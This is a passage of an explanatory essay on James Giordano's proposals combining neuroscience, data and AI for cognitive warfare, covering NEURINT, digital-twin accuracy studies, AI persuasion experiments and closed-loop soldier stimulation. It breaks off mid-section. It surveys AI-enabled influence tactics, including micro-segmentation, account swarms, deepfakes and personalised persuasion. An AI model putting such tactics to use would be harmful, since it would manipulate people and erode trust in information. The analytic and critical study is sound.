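# James Giordano on how AI, neurotechnology and cognitive warfare combine

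## Who Giordano is and what he means by convergence

James Giordano is a neuroscientist and ethicist who has spent much of his career on the military uses of brain science. According to the podcast Radio Stockdale, he served in the US Navy as an aerospace physiologist, a specialist in how flight affects the body, and directed the aerospace training centre at the Marine Corps air station at Cherry Point. He is professor emeritus of neurology and biochemistry at Georgetown University Medical Center. His official Institute for National Strategic Studies profile, *James Giordano*, also lists a seat on the ethics advisory panel of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and an advisory post with the Joint Staff. As of 2026, he heads the National Defense University's centre for the study of strategic deterrence and weapons of mass destruction. He also advises the Assistant Secretary of War for chemical,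 biological, radiological and nuclear matters, according to the author's note in *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (Giordano, 2026). He is therefore an advocate as well as an analyst, and he ends two of his 2026 essays by asking the government to set up new centres for the work they describe.

Giordano's main argument is that brain science becomes a practical instrument of conflict once it is combined with large datasets and AI. He uses "neuroS/T", short for neuroscience and technology, for every method that measures the brain or changes how it works. Convergence is the combination of neuroS/T, data and AI. He holds that this combination, unlike any of its parts alone, can be used to estimate how particular people or whole populations will think and act, and to find the points at which somebody could influence them.

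### Assess, affect, multiply

Giordano set out the scheme in a chapter on what he calls "Mind-Tech" in *Human, Machine, War* (2025), a collection of military essays edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie. He sorts the tools into three groups. The first assesses the brain through genetic tests, scans such as functional MRI, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp (EEG), and biomarkers, which are measurable substances or functions elsewhere in the body used as proxies for brain processes that are hard to sample. The second affects the brain and includes drugs, gene editing, and electrical or magnetic stimulation. The third consists of big data, machine learning and AI, which he calls "force multipliers", a military term for anything that makes existing forces more effective.

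The groups work in sequence. Giordano compares assessment to reconnaissance because measuring the brain reveals targets for intervention. The multipliers then improve both steps by comparing one person's measurements with those of many others. Slides for an earlier talk, Giordano (2020), *Big Data and Big Implications for Bio-cybersecurity*, cover layers of data from genes and anatomy through chemical markers and brain imaging to behaviour and social dynamics, for individuals, groups and populations, over whole lifetimes. The slides also list the requirements for such a system, which are very large data banks, repeated measurement over time, real-time access and "non-anonymity". The last requirement is important because anonymous records can reveal a pattern in a population, but anyone who wants to act on a particular person has to know which record is theirs.

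Most of the tools for assessing and affecting the brain already exist, many in hospitals, and Giordano is fairly careful in describing them. He notes that genes are only a blueprint whose expression depends heavily on environment, and that stimulation through the skull has diffuse effects that vary with context. The multiplier is the bolder part of his scheme and most needs evidence.

Giordano places the turn toward practical use between 2008 and 2014. *Redefining Neuroweapons* (DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano, 2020), published in the National Defense University's journal PRISM, describes two reports to the US government. By its account, an expert committee judged in 2008 that neuroS/T was too immature for operational use in warfare, intelligence or national security, and the same committee found in 2014 that several areas of it had become usable. The endnote to this passage cites a 2017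 chapter that Giordano co-wrote rather than either report, so readers get the committee's findings second-hand. A finding that a tool could be used also does not show that it works in the field.

### Neurodata and its two risks

The PRISM article then discusses neurodata, which is data about a person's brain or data from which someone could infer brain states and traits. DeFranco and colleagues argue that laboratories, clinics and consumer genetics firms are accumulating this data faster than anyone is protecting it, and they see two ways someone could use it to harm people.

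One way to misuse brain data is to falsify it. An intruder who alters a medical record can change how doctors, employers or commanders treat the person it describes. Defence IQ's *Neurodata & Defence* describes two kinds of false record. A record "faked bad" gives a healthy officer the signs of a psychiatric predisposition, and the officer loses a clearance or a post. A record "faked good" hides a real condition and leaves an unfit person in a sensitive job. Both require a breached database and an institution that trusts its records, but no advance in neuroscience. Because people regard the brain as the source of the mind, a false brain record may do more damage than other false records.

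The other risk is that an attacker uses genuine neurodata to find a biological vulnerability that chosen people have and others lack, then designs an effect that exploits it. Giordano repeats the point in his 2025 chapter, where he calls it "precision pathologies" and gives the example of drug-discovery software that also generated harmful compounds. The software is a real case of dual use, meaning research that can serve both medical and hostile ends. But it does not show that anyone can pick out victims by their brain data, and this second risk remains a forecast.

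### The 2026 designs

Two essays from the summer of 2026 turn the general scheme into proposals. Neuroscientists have mostly studied individuals in laboratories, which is a poor guide to how a population behaves. In *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace* (2026), Giordano and Robert Schmidle, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, accept this and propose population neuroanalytics to address it. Machine-learning systems would search biological, psychological, social, cultural, economic and informational data on large numbers of people for recurring links between brain mechanisms, psychological tendencies, social interaction and collective action. They would also compare individuals with groups in both directions.

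The next step in the same essay is "synthetic cognitive modeling", in which planners could try out possible futures on virtual stand-ins for people, organisations and populations. The authors say such models may help to identify, among other things, falling trust in institutions, paths to radicalisation and likely reactions to a crisis. They say that the models would not replicate actual brains and that perfect prediction is unrealistic, but argue that even imperfect prediction can give a strategic advantage.

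It is less clear how much of this exists. Giordano and Schmidle write that sophisticated probabilistic models are "now achievable", but they also ask the Department of War to fund research in population neuroanalytics and build infrastructure for combining behavioural, sociological and neurocognitive datasets. The essay seems to be a research proposal, some parts of which already work.

The more detailed design is NEURINT (neurocognitive intelligence), a proposed intelligence discipline that would study how adversaries think and decide. *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) describes a system that would work roughly as follows.

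1. Data come in from thirteen kinds of source, among them intelligence reports, multilingual media, demographic and economic statistics, social network structures, communications metadata and historical databases.
2. Specialised AI agents each take one aspect of the problem. One analyses political discourse, another models the psychology of leaders, others follow cultural narratives and sentiment on social media, and one brings in neuroscientific findings on stress, threat perception and bias in decisions. Further agents check the results against historical precedent and fresh intelligence.
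3. A supervising layer of software combines their work into a single assessment and revises it as information arrives.
4. From all this the system builds cognitive digital twins, computer models that estimate how a person, organisation or population is likely to respond to events.
5. Human analysts interpret the results, check them, set priorities and answer for the decisions.

The output is a set of probabilities about which decisions a leadership might take under given conditions, at what point it might escalate, and where it might be open to influence. The authors write that "the objective is not perfect prediction, but fortified strategic anticipation", and that NEURINT "should never become fully automated". They want it used before hostile action begins. One of their cases is a foreign biotechnology programme. Ordinary intelligence work might locate the laboratories and the money, while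 analysts using NEURINT would try to explain why the programme's leaders want the capability and what would make them take greater risks.

The system uses very little data from brains, despite having "neuro" in its name. None of its thirteen sources is, by name, a measurement of the nervous system, and neuroscience serves mainly as background knowledge for the twins. An earlier version, described in the Potomac Institute's *Integrative Computational and Neurocognitive Science and Technology for Intelligence Operations*, relied much more on brain measurements. Software would analyse media and communications, and forecasting models would feed campaign-planning tools. A "cognitive test bed" would then try the planned messages on people representative of the target while instruments recorded their neural and bodily reactions. Analysts might also wear EEG sensors so that the system could allow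 for their own mental filters. The 2026 definition still includes using neuroscience to improve analysts' performance, but its forecasts of adversaries are based on behavioural and social data.

### From data to prediction

In an interview for The Hastings Center's *Bioethics Chats*, Giordano said that "predictive neuroscience", which combines brain imaging, genetics and AI, could improve the surveillance of people identified as threats to public safety, under strict oversight to avoid bias. Its forecasts are only probabilities, and their usefulness depends heavily on how rare the threats are.

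An example with invented numbers shows why. A test screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. It flags 99% of the threats (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The test catches 99 of the 100 threats, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only about 1% of the 10,098 people flagged are threats. For even half of them to be threats, the test would have to clear about 99.99% of the harmless people, and no result discussed below comes close to that.

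A larger share of the test's flags are correct when somebody has narrowed the field first. If ordinary police work has produced a list of 1,000 people that includes the same 100 threats, the same test flags 99 of them and 9 others, so about 92% of its flags are correct. Giordano's remark concerned people already identified as threats, so the objection applies less to that use than to any plan to screen a population for signs of radicalisation. It hardly applies to a model of one known leader, where the difficulty is whether the model captures that person at all.

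The nearest evidence comes from AI "digital twins" of ordinary people. Researchers give a large language model a long record of what someone has said about themselves, ask it new questions, and compare its answers with the person's own. Early results looked strong. One team built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85% accuracy on a standard social survey. Another built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, and reported 88%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers calculate these figures by dividing the twin's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own answers some weeks later. The raw accuracy for Twin-2K-500 was about 72%.

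Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the second set of twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They recruited 1,784 of the original participants for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job, and gave the twins the same questions. They also ran versions of the model with less information about each person. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer came to the person's on the response scale, with 1 as a perfect match. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers predicted which people would answer higher and which lower.

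| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no AI) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (AI model alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record did not make the model significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did. It did help the model rank people, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. The twins' answers varied less than the human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, and their answers tended to show better reasoning and more knowledge than those of the people they represented. These weaknesses are a problem for a military user, since the leaders and movements that NEURINT would study are seldom moderate.

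Part of the explanation lies in what an accuracy score rewards. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four public datasets by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's deviation from the average

Most people are fairly close to the average, so a model can score well by predicting the average for everybody, and the language models did much the same. The squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%, and guessing the average of the other participants' answers beat the AI in all four datasets.

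Some of the deviation might have been noise that no model could predict, because people answer inconsistently. Ahn and colleagues could check this because participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice. About 61% of the variation in deviations was stable from one occasion to the next. Nearly all of that stable part was specific to the question, such as liking jazz or disliking coriander, and only a little was a general habit of answering high or low. The AI recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. So the information exists, but the AI mostly did not get it from a general profile. Training the models further on human answers made them do worse on this measure.

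Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reached a similar view by a different method. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and added one on what partisans believe about their opponents, chosen because party identity should make people easier to predict. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test based on personality questionnaires, likewise concludes that low average error does not prove individualised behaviour, though GPT-4 was a partial exception on some traits.

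On this evidence, Giordano's claim about populations is stronger than his claim about individuals, although the averages were not reliable either. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' mean answer differed significantly from the human mean on 105 of 164 outcomes. Results on politics, the subject that matters most to his intended users, are mixed. Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations on political questions. Ahn and colleagues found that the AI recovered about a quarter of the question-specific signal on ten items about support for policies, and almost none on other kinds of item.

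None of these studies tested NEURINT. They used surveys of co-operative Americans, whereas an intelligence service would be modelling people who may be hiding their intentions, using records of what those people have done. Those records could help Giordano's case. If earlier answers to the same question are the best guide, a twin built on a leader's conduct in similar past crises might predict better than one built on a general profile, provided there have been enough such crises. Newer AI models may also do better than those Peng and colleagues tried, which ranged up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but changing the model within that range made little difference.

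### Whether brain data add anything

All of these twins used only words and survey answers. Giordano's case for convergence implies that neural data would improve them. Research on "neuroforecasting", which uses the brain activity of a small group to predict the choices of a large one, offers some support for this.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, scanned the brains of 37 people deciding whether to fund projects and 40 people deciding whether to watch videos. They then tried to forecast choices about the same items in larger online samples of 2,956 and 992 people. The laboratory groups' choices explained about 10% of the variation in online demand for the projects and under 1% for the videos, and neither result was significant. Activity in two brain regions explained 25% and 22%, respectively. Nearly all of the useful signal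 came from the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in early emotional response, and it still predicted demand when the online sample differed demographically from the people in the scanner.

The researchers' explanation matters a great deal for Giordano. They suggest that people's early emotional responses are much the same, while later deliberation adds individual differences. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which they associate with that later stage, predicted the choices of the people being scanned but not the crowd's. So brain data improved the forecast of the group by capturing what people share. That fits population neuroanalytics, and it fits the old NEURINT test bed rather well, since a couple of dozen volunteers might stand in for a population that nobody can scan, but it doesn't help with building a twin of one particular general.

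*Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, a smaller study, reports a similar result. One EEG measure, averaged over viewers of business pitches, correlated at 0.66 with the money the entrepreneurs later raised, while the viewers' own predictions correlated at 0.46. The reported significance levels imply a sample of only about 14 pitches, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

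TRIBE v2 is probably the closest thing to convergence in the literal sense, AI trained on a large body of brain data. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes it as a single model that predicts fMRI responses to sights, sounds and language across hundreds of people. Its main limitation, which its developers acknowledge, is that it treats the brain as a passive observer and does not yet cover how the brain produces behaviour. It goes from stimulus to brain activity, but Giordano's designs also need the step from brain activity to action. A direct test of his claim would be to build two twins of the same person, one with brain data and one without, and see which better predicted what that person did next. The twin studies described here did not make that comparison.

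## Cognitive warfare, NATO and AI-enabled influence

Giordano wants better models of how people think because he expects states to fight over thinking itself. This is usually called cognitive warfare, hostile action meant to change how people perceive, judge and decide. Writers disagree about how much more the term covers, and Giordano does not settle the question in his 2026 essays.

### The contrast with PSYOP

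Armed forces have long used psychological operations (PSYOP), which are messages intended to change the attitudes and behaviour of chosen audiences. Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Changing Character of Engagement*, says that the objective of cognitive warfare is "not what individuals think, but rather, the way they think". On his account, PSYOP is meant to alter beliefs, while cognitive warfare is meant to damage an adversary's ability to perceive a situation accurately, reason about it and act coherently.

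An army besieging a town is using PSYOP if it persuades the defenders with leaflets that no help is coming. It is doing something closer to what Giordano means by cognitive warfare if it floods their headquarters with contradictory reports until the staff trust none of them and put off every decision. This can work without changing anybody's opinion of the war.

The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Giordano's list of tactics begins with this sort of overload but also includes "narrative shaping", which changes what people regard as true or legitimate, something PSYOP units already do. In his January essay *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, he measures success partly by lasting changes in an attitude, people's willingness to support military action. The distinction describes a kind of effect rather well, but it doesn't separate one set of activities from another.

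### Three levels and five uses of AI

The January essay sorts cognitive attacks into three levels. At the biological level, an attacker uses drugs or devices to alter a person's capacity to think. At the psychological level, the attacker targets how people frame events and what they feel about them. At the social level, the attacker targets cohesion, including shared narratives and trust in institutions.

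An attack can start at any level and spread to the others. A "bottom-up" attack acts on the body in order to change minds and then groups. A "top-down" attack sets groups against each other and relies on the resulting fear and stress to affect individuals. A "middle-out" attack starts with psychology and works in both directions. Propagandists have always used the last two, so the new element is biological. Giordano suggests that an attacker could alter people's arousal or attention to make them more susceptible to certain messages, then send them those messages. He gives no example of anyone doing this.

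In *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon*, Krewson (2025) imagines a version that needs no drug or brain device. Krewson is the architect of NATO's cognitive warfare concept, but she was writing in a personal capacity. She describes a future in which an attacker gets access to smartwatch data and delivers emotive content when the wearer's heart rate suggests stress or fatigue. She cites no test of whether such timing makes a message more persuasive.

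AI mostly serves the psychological and social levels. Giordano lists five uses:

1. It can divide a population into small segments according to psychology and behaviour.
2. It can adjust narratives in real time and across channels.
3. It can automate amplification, for example with swarms of accounts that make a view look popular.
4. It can fake credibility with deepfakes, synthetic experts and forged evidence.
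5. It can exploit biases, such as fear and hostility towards outsiders.

People did all of these things before AI, but Giordano claims that AI does them faster and with more precise targeting. He adds that defenders can use similar methods to detect networks of fake accounts.

### What NATO's scientists wrote

Giordano wrote the January essay in response to *Cognitive Warfare*, a report that NATO's Chief Scientist published in December 2025. He says he worked on NATO's first studies of the subject from 2018. According to the report, NATO's Science and Technology Organization began its first related projects, on social media and hybrid warfare, in 2019 and 2020, and a NATO innovation hub began exploring cognitive warfare itself in 2020. Giordano may be counting preparatory work or work for another NATO body. The report does not mention him, so the evidence for his role here is his own account.

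The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or of any government. Its researchers describe the goal of cognitive warfare as exploiting the way people think, by any means, to disrupt or steer their decisions. They count 20 research activities involving more than 200 experts from 26 countries. Only six of the 20 are open to the public, and the report has no measurements of how well any cognitive attack has worked, so it is better evidence of NATO's interest than of the size of the threat.

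Giordano and the NATO researchers both consider cognitive warfare broader than PSYOP and regard whole societies as targets. The report's "House Model", a diagram of the knowledge NATO needs, has three fields of study as its pillars: cognitive neuroscience, cognitive and behavioural science, and social and cultural science. These closely match Giordano's three levels, though his levels are also places to attack.

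Readers of Giordano's essay could easily miss how his position differs from that of the NATO researchers. The researchers say their studies are purely defensive, although the Chief Scientist writes in the foreword of the ability to "defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare. Giordano openly asks for both. He also emphasises precise targeting, while the researchers say that cognitive warfare need not have a specific audience and that those waging it may not know what behaviour will result. They also note that cognition is not a recognised domain of operations, as land, sea, air, space and cyber are.

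Giordano's four recommendations are therefore his own:

- permanent teams that combine behavioural science, data science and intelligence to give warning of cognitive attacks;
- training, assessment and protection for troops' thinking, which he calls "neuro-AI readiness and resilience";
- military doctrine that plans for cognitive effects alongside cyber, electronic warfare, space and information activities;
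- wider ethical and legal frameworks for dual-use neuroS/T and AI.

NATO had already begun some of this. It lists a project on indicators and warnings in cyberspace, which was under way in April 2025, and another on ethical and legal challenges, which was planned.

### The argument for a separate doctrine

The August 2026 essay by Giordano and Schmidle contains the fullest version of the argument. They argue that all conflict works through the human nervous system, that neuroscience exposes weaknesses there, and that AI lets an attacker exploit those weaknesses precisely and at scale. They conclude that cognition needs a doctrine of its own.

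The first step is true, but it is true of all persuasion. Diplomacy, sanctions and bombing all influence behaviour through somebody's brain, as the authors say, and so do advertising, teaching and a polite request. The premise therefore cannot show that one kind of persuasion is new, or that brain science is the best way to understand it. Economists, for example, predict how people respond to a price rise without using neuroscience.

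For the second step, Giordano and Schmidle describe the brain networks involved in noticing threats, forming an identity and making decisions. They also draw on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly compares what it perceives with what it expects. From this they conclude that people favour their own group and accept stories that fit their beliefs, especially under threat. Psychologists can establish all of that by observing behaviour, and a propagandist cannot work out what to write from knowing which network is active.

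The authors also acknowledge that most current cognitive warfare is indirect and works through media, social networks and conversation. They predict that drugs, microbes and directed energy will allow more direct attacks. Neuroscience may still help with the indirect kind, though this is a much more modest claim than saying the brain has become a battlespace. The neuroforecasting experiments described earlier found that a small group's brain activity could improve predictions of what a large group would choose, and a campaign could use this method to select messages.

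### Testing precision and scale

Researchers have tested the third step most, and they have found more support for scale than for precision. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 AI models, and the researchers measured how far their agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale.

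Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade and giving it better instructions mattered much more, increasing the effect by up to 51% and 27% respectively. The most persuasive set-up shifted people's views by about 16 points. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

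People are harder to persuade about elections, since many have already decided how to vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI model before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

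*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that gives Giordano better support on precision. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When the model had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details, it did about as well as a human. The much larger British study deserves more weight, but it does not settle the question of personalisation, particularly for an attacker with richer data than a few demographic facts.

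These participants had agreed to talk to a machine, whereas a hostile campaign must first get people's attention. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive, and models have improved since. The experiments show that AI could be a powerful tool for PSYOP. The greater difficulty for Giordano is that they measured changes in opinion, so they do not test his distinctive claim that an attacker can impair the way people think.

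GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to state security agencies, is an example from outside the laboratory. Krewson describes its "Smart Propaganda System" using leaked documents reported by The New York Times. The system follows online debates, mines social media profiles and generates adaptive propaganda, which covers at least the first two of Giordano's five uses. GoLaxy claims it can track more than 180,000 accounts on X in Hong Kong and build profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures. During Taiwan's 2024 elections, the system recommended narratives meant to weaken the Democratic Progressive Party.

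The party's candidate won the presidency anyway. The campaign may still have reduced his margin, but Krewson gives no measure of its influence on votes or opinions. According to Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected more than 45,000 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before. Those figures indicate the scale of the effort, but they don't measure its effect either.

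Deimantas Steponavicius, a former British government strategist, made a similar objection in HSToday's *The Challenge of Building a Cognitive Warfare Doctrine*. He was replying to Giordano and Jocelyn Garcia, whose HSToday article *Cognitive Engagement as a Strategic Imperative of Irregular Warfare* cites Chinese and Russian doctrine and then describes adversaries as increasingly adept at exploiting cognition. Steponavicius answers that a published doctrine is only a declared intention. He points to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation known for its troll campaigns, whose measured effects on opinion have generally been modest and short-lived, according to independent analysts.

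### Is drugging a commander cognitive warfare?

A doctrine needs a clearly defined subject. In one hypothetical case, an agent slips a sedative into a commander's coffee, and the commander misjudges an attack because he cannot concentrate. In a second case, the agent instead plants a forged report, and the commander reasons well from it but sends his troops to the wrong place.

Giordano's answer differs between texts. The sedative fits the biological level in his January essay, but in April he describes cognitive warfare as using information to influence neural processes, and a sedative carries no information. The forged report does carry information, but it changes what the commander believes without impairing his thinking, so by Giordano's distinction it looks more like PSYOP or ordinary deception.

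Other writers are just as divided. Dick reviewed the literature in *Defining Cognitive Warfare* and sorted the definitions into two camps. "Minimalists" treat cognitive warfare as a branch of information warfare or psychological operations, usually waged by states. "Maximalists" define it by its effect on cognition and allow any method, including physical force. The table applies the main definitions to the two cases.

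| Definition | Drugging the commander | Deceiving him |
|---|---|---|
| Giordano, January 2026: attack at any of three levels | Yes | Yes |
| Giordano, April 2026: information used to change how people think | No | Doubtful |
| NATO report: altering behaviour through cognition by any means | Yes | Yes |
| Minimalist, as described by Dick | No | Yes |
| Maximalist, as described by Dick | Yes | Yes |

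Dick prefers the broad definition because it can cover new techniques without revision. She would also drop the requirement that the attacker intend the cognitive effect. That seems to go too far, since artillery that keeps a commander awake would then count as cognitive warfare whatever the gunners intended, and so, probably, would nearly every battle.

In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) instead define cognitive warfare as a continuing contest over human decision-making in which each side adapts to the other. They judge the result by whether decisions become slower or worse. This explains what the drug and the forgery have in common, but it doesn't help a planner much in deciding who should be responsible for either or which rules apply. Deceiving an enemy commander, for example, is usually a lawful ruse, while poisoning him is not. The narrow definition looks more useful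 for writing doctrine, with attacks on the body handled separately.

### Livieratos's critique

Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who has written Army concepts on information and decision-making, thinks the argument over definitions is largely a distraction. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* (2026), he says PSYOP has always targeted adversaries' decisions, and that a new label lets the armed forces avoid asking why earlier efforts failed. He doesn't claim influence is useless, but he expects cognitive warfare to fail as an American military programme for four reasons.

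The first is measurement. Companies with good data still struggle to tell which advertising works, and some research suggests that they waste a large share of what they spend on it, sometimes more than 95%. An army knows far less about an enemy headquarters, and nobody can see what the commander there would have decided without the operation. Rushing and colleagues propose measuring delays and errors in decisions, but Livieratos replies that even an observer inside the command post could not tell how much of a delay came from the operation and how much from fatigue, bad organisation or chance.

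Public norms are another obstacle. In a CBS News poll from February 2002, 74% of Americans disapproved of the government using disinformation or false stories. Other polls at the time found that 53% opposed government-sanctioned torture of suspected terrorists, and only 24% disapproved of attacks on terrorists that were likely to kill civilians. The Pentagon also closed its new Office of Strategic Influence in that period, after an unsubstantiated allegation that it would plant false stories abroad. The polls are more than twenty years old, so they are weak evidence of what Americans would accept now.

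These two problems create a political one, because programmes that cannot show results and that the public dislikes are easy to cut. Livieratos reports that Congress reduced the military's information operations budget by 74% between 2009 and 2015. American troops left Iraq during those years, which may account for part of the fall, but he says the cut did not track overall operational spending. A congressional staff member compared the programmes to "weak gazelles" that could be picked off. The final problem is organisational, because no central body develops these activities or protects their funding.

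Giordano has not answered Livieratos by name, but some of the proposals he and Schmidle made in August address the same problems. They want a permanent joint centre to house the work, and a ten-year research portfolio because they consider short funding cycles inadequate. They also call for "rigorous methodologies for measuring cognitive effects and evaluating operational outcomes". They propose ethical and legal governance in response to public disapproval, which might reassure some people but would not make the public approve of lying to foreign audiences.

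The call for measurement implies that good methods are still missing. In April, Giordano had acknowledged that it is hard to tell how much of a change in thinking or behaviour is due to a particular operation. Livieratos is probably right about enemy commanders in the middle of a battle. His argument is weaker for defence, because an army can run exercises in which only some of its staffs face a flood of false reports, then compare the two groups' decisions. That would show whether training helps, which is a good reason to start with the resilience part of Giordano's programme.

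Measurement also does not solve attribution, which Steponavicius calls perhaps the hardest unsolved problem in the field. The warning teams Giordano wants would have to distinguish foreign operations from ordinary domestic argument. If they could not, more data on public sentiment would mostly give them more false alarms.

### Congress asks for a definition

The Senate Armed Services Committee also found, in its report on the 2026 defence authorisation bill, that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" about cognitive warfare, according to HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare*. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* reports that the Pentagon had until 31 March 2026 to define cognitive warfare, relate it to existing doctrine, identify the organisations responsible and assess the value of "narrative intelligence", meaning intelligence about the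 story an adversary is trying to build.

In Small Wars Journal, Rushing and Xu cite the committee's report for this, though commentators often describe it as a requirement of the authorisation act itself. The Pentagon would normally follow the report, but it does not have the force of a statute.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a definition. In May, five weeks after the deadline, Rushing and Xu offered their own in response to the request and still described the matter as unsettled. In June, Representative Kat Cammack proposed an amendment, *Strategy for Countering Foreign Malign Influence Activities Conducted in Cognitive Domain*, that would require the Pentagon to produce a strategy as well.

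Work on the weapons is going ahead before the wording is settled. Three days after the deadline, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was launching a cognitive warfare initiative, with new capabilities due in three to five years. Sam Gray, the office's chief technology officer for autonomy and AI, said he needed to measure its effectiveness, for example by checking whether a narrative "resonated" as expected. That would measure how an audience received a message, which PSYOP units have been trying to do for decades.

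## Brain-computer interfaces and the monitored soldier

Giordano also wants to apply convergence to a country's own troops by monitoring their bodies and brains and eventually adjusting both. Discussions of "cyborg soldiers" tend to conflate devices with very different abilities.

A body sensor measures signals such as heart rate and temperature, from which software can only infer brain activity. A brain reader records neural activity itself, through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. A stimulator sends energy into the nervous system and need not measure anything. A closed-loop system takes measurements and uses them to adjust its intervention without waiting for a human command. A brain-computer interface (BCI) may read the brain, stimulate it or do both. A heart monitor does neither, so it is not a BCI. The table sorts the devices that Giordano has written about or commented on.

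| Device | What it does | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| WARP chest patch | Senses the body | Fielding due from late 2025 |
| Neurable headset for the Air Force | Reads the brain | Under study |
| BrainGate speech implant | Reads the brain | Clinical trials |
| Deep brain stimulation | Stimulates, sometimes in a closed loop | Medical use |
| Nerve or skull stimulation triggered by WARP | Closed loop | Proposed, though the stimulators exist |
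| Automatic drug delivery triggered by WARP | Closed loop | Proposed |
| AI-driven visual prosthesis | Closed loop | Clinical trials |
| N3 headset | Meant to read and stimulate | Programme over, successors experimental |
| Two-way implants for special forces | Read and stimulate | Forecast for 2030 |

### From TITAN to WARP

Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, start with a proposal their research group made to DARPA around 2010 for a "tiered integrative tracking and analysis network", or TITAN. It would have monitored deployed troops remotely and helped them withstand biological threats. TITAN was never built. They say the sensors, communications and computers of the time were not good enough.

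They see the Wearable All-hazard Remote-monitoring Program (WARP) as progress towards the same end. Burkhalter (2025) describes the device for the Army in *Delivering on our Commitments using Wearable Hazard Monitoring Technology*. A chest patch holds more than 25 sensors, and a unit the size of a key fob sends the data to a command post. The system reports heart rate, breathing and core temperature among more than 400 metrics, which also cover areas such as sleep, recovery and injury risk. It also connects to separate detectors for chemical agents and radiation. Burkhalter does not mention recording brain activity.

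The essay prematurely describes special operations forces as having deployed the system. In the same month, Breaking Defense's *Special operators to deploy wearable to keep tabs on vitals* reported that the device was still a prototype, due to be fielded by the end of 2025 on a scale officials would not disclose. *4ID successfully tests new technology to triage and evacuate Soldiers*, a news item from the manufacturer, LifeLens, describes an Army infantry division's test of wearable sensors in early 2026, but this does not establish that special operations units now wear the patch.

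Burkhalter gives two examples of the patch helping someone. At a Ranger competition, a commander saw that a soldier's vital signs were still rising after he had stopped to rest. Medics found early rhabdomyolysis, a muscle condition that can lead to kidney failure. In another exercise, a LifeLens employee spotted a dangerous heart rhythm in a participant whom medics were treating for asthma. Both are the programme's own success stories, reported without a count of false alarms. In both cases a person looked at the data and decided what to do, but the additions Giordano and DiEuliis envisage would often remove that person.

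### A loop from stress to stimulation

They consider stimulating the vagus nerve the most feasible addition. This nerve connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut and helps calm the body after stress. They also suggest stimulating the brain through the skull. Electrical stimulators are light enough to carry in the field, while magnetic ones are bulkier and would suit command posts. Such a loop would work roughly as follows.

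1. The patch records a fast heart rate and other signs of strain.
2. Software judges that the soldier is overstressed and losing focus.
3. The software switches on a stimulator, and the soldier does nothing.
4. The stimulation calms the body or sharpens attention, if it works.
5. The patch measures again, and the software continues, changes or stops the stimulation.

The judgement in step 2 is difficult because a heart can race from fear, heat, illness or running upstairs, and a soldier sprinting for cover needs a fast heartbeat. The check in step 5 has a related weakness, because the patch can detect that the heart has slowed but not whether the soldier is thinking better. A loop could therefore reach its target and leave the soldier worse at the job.

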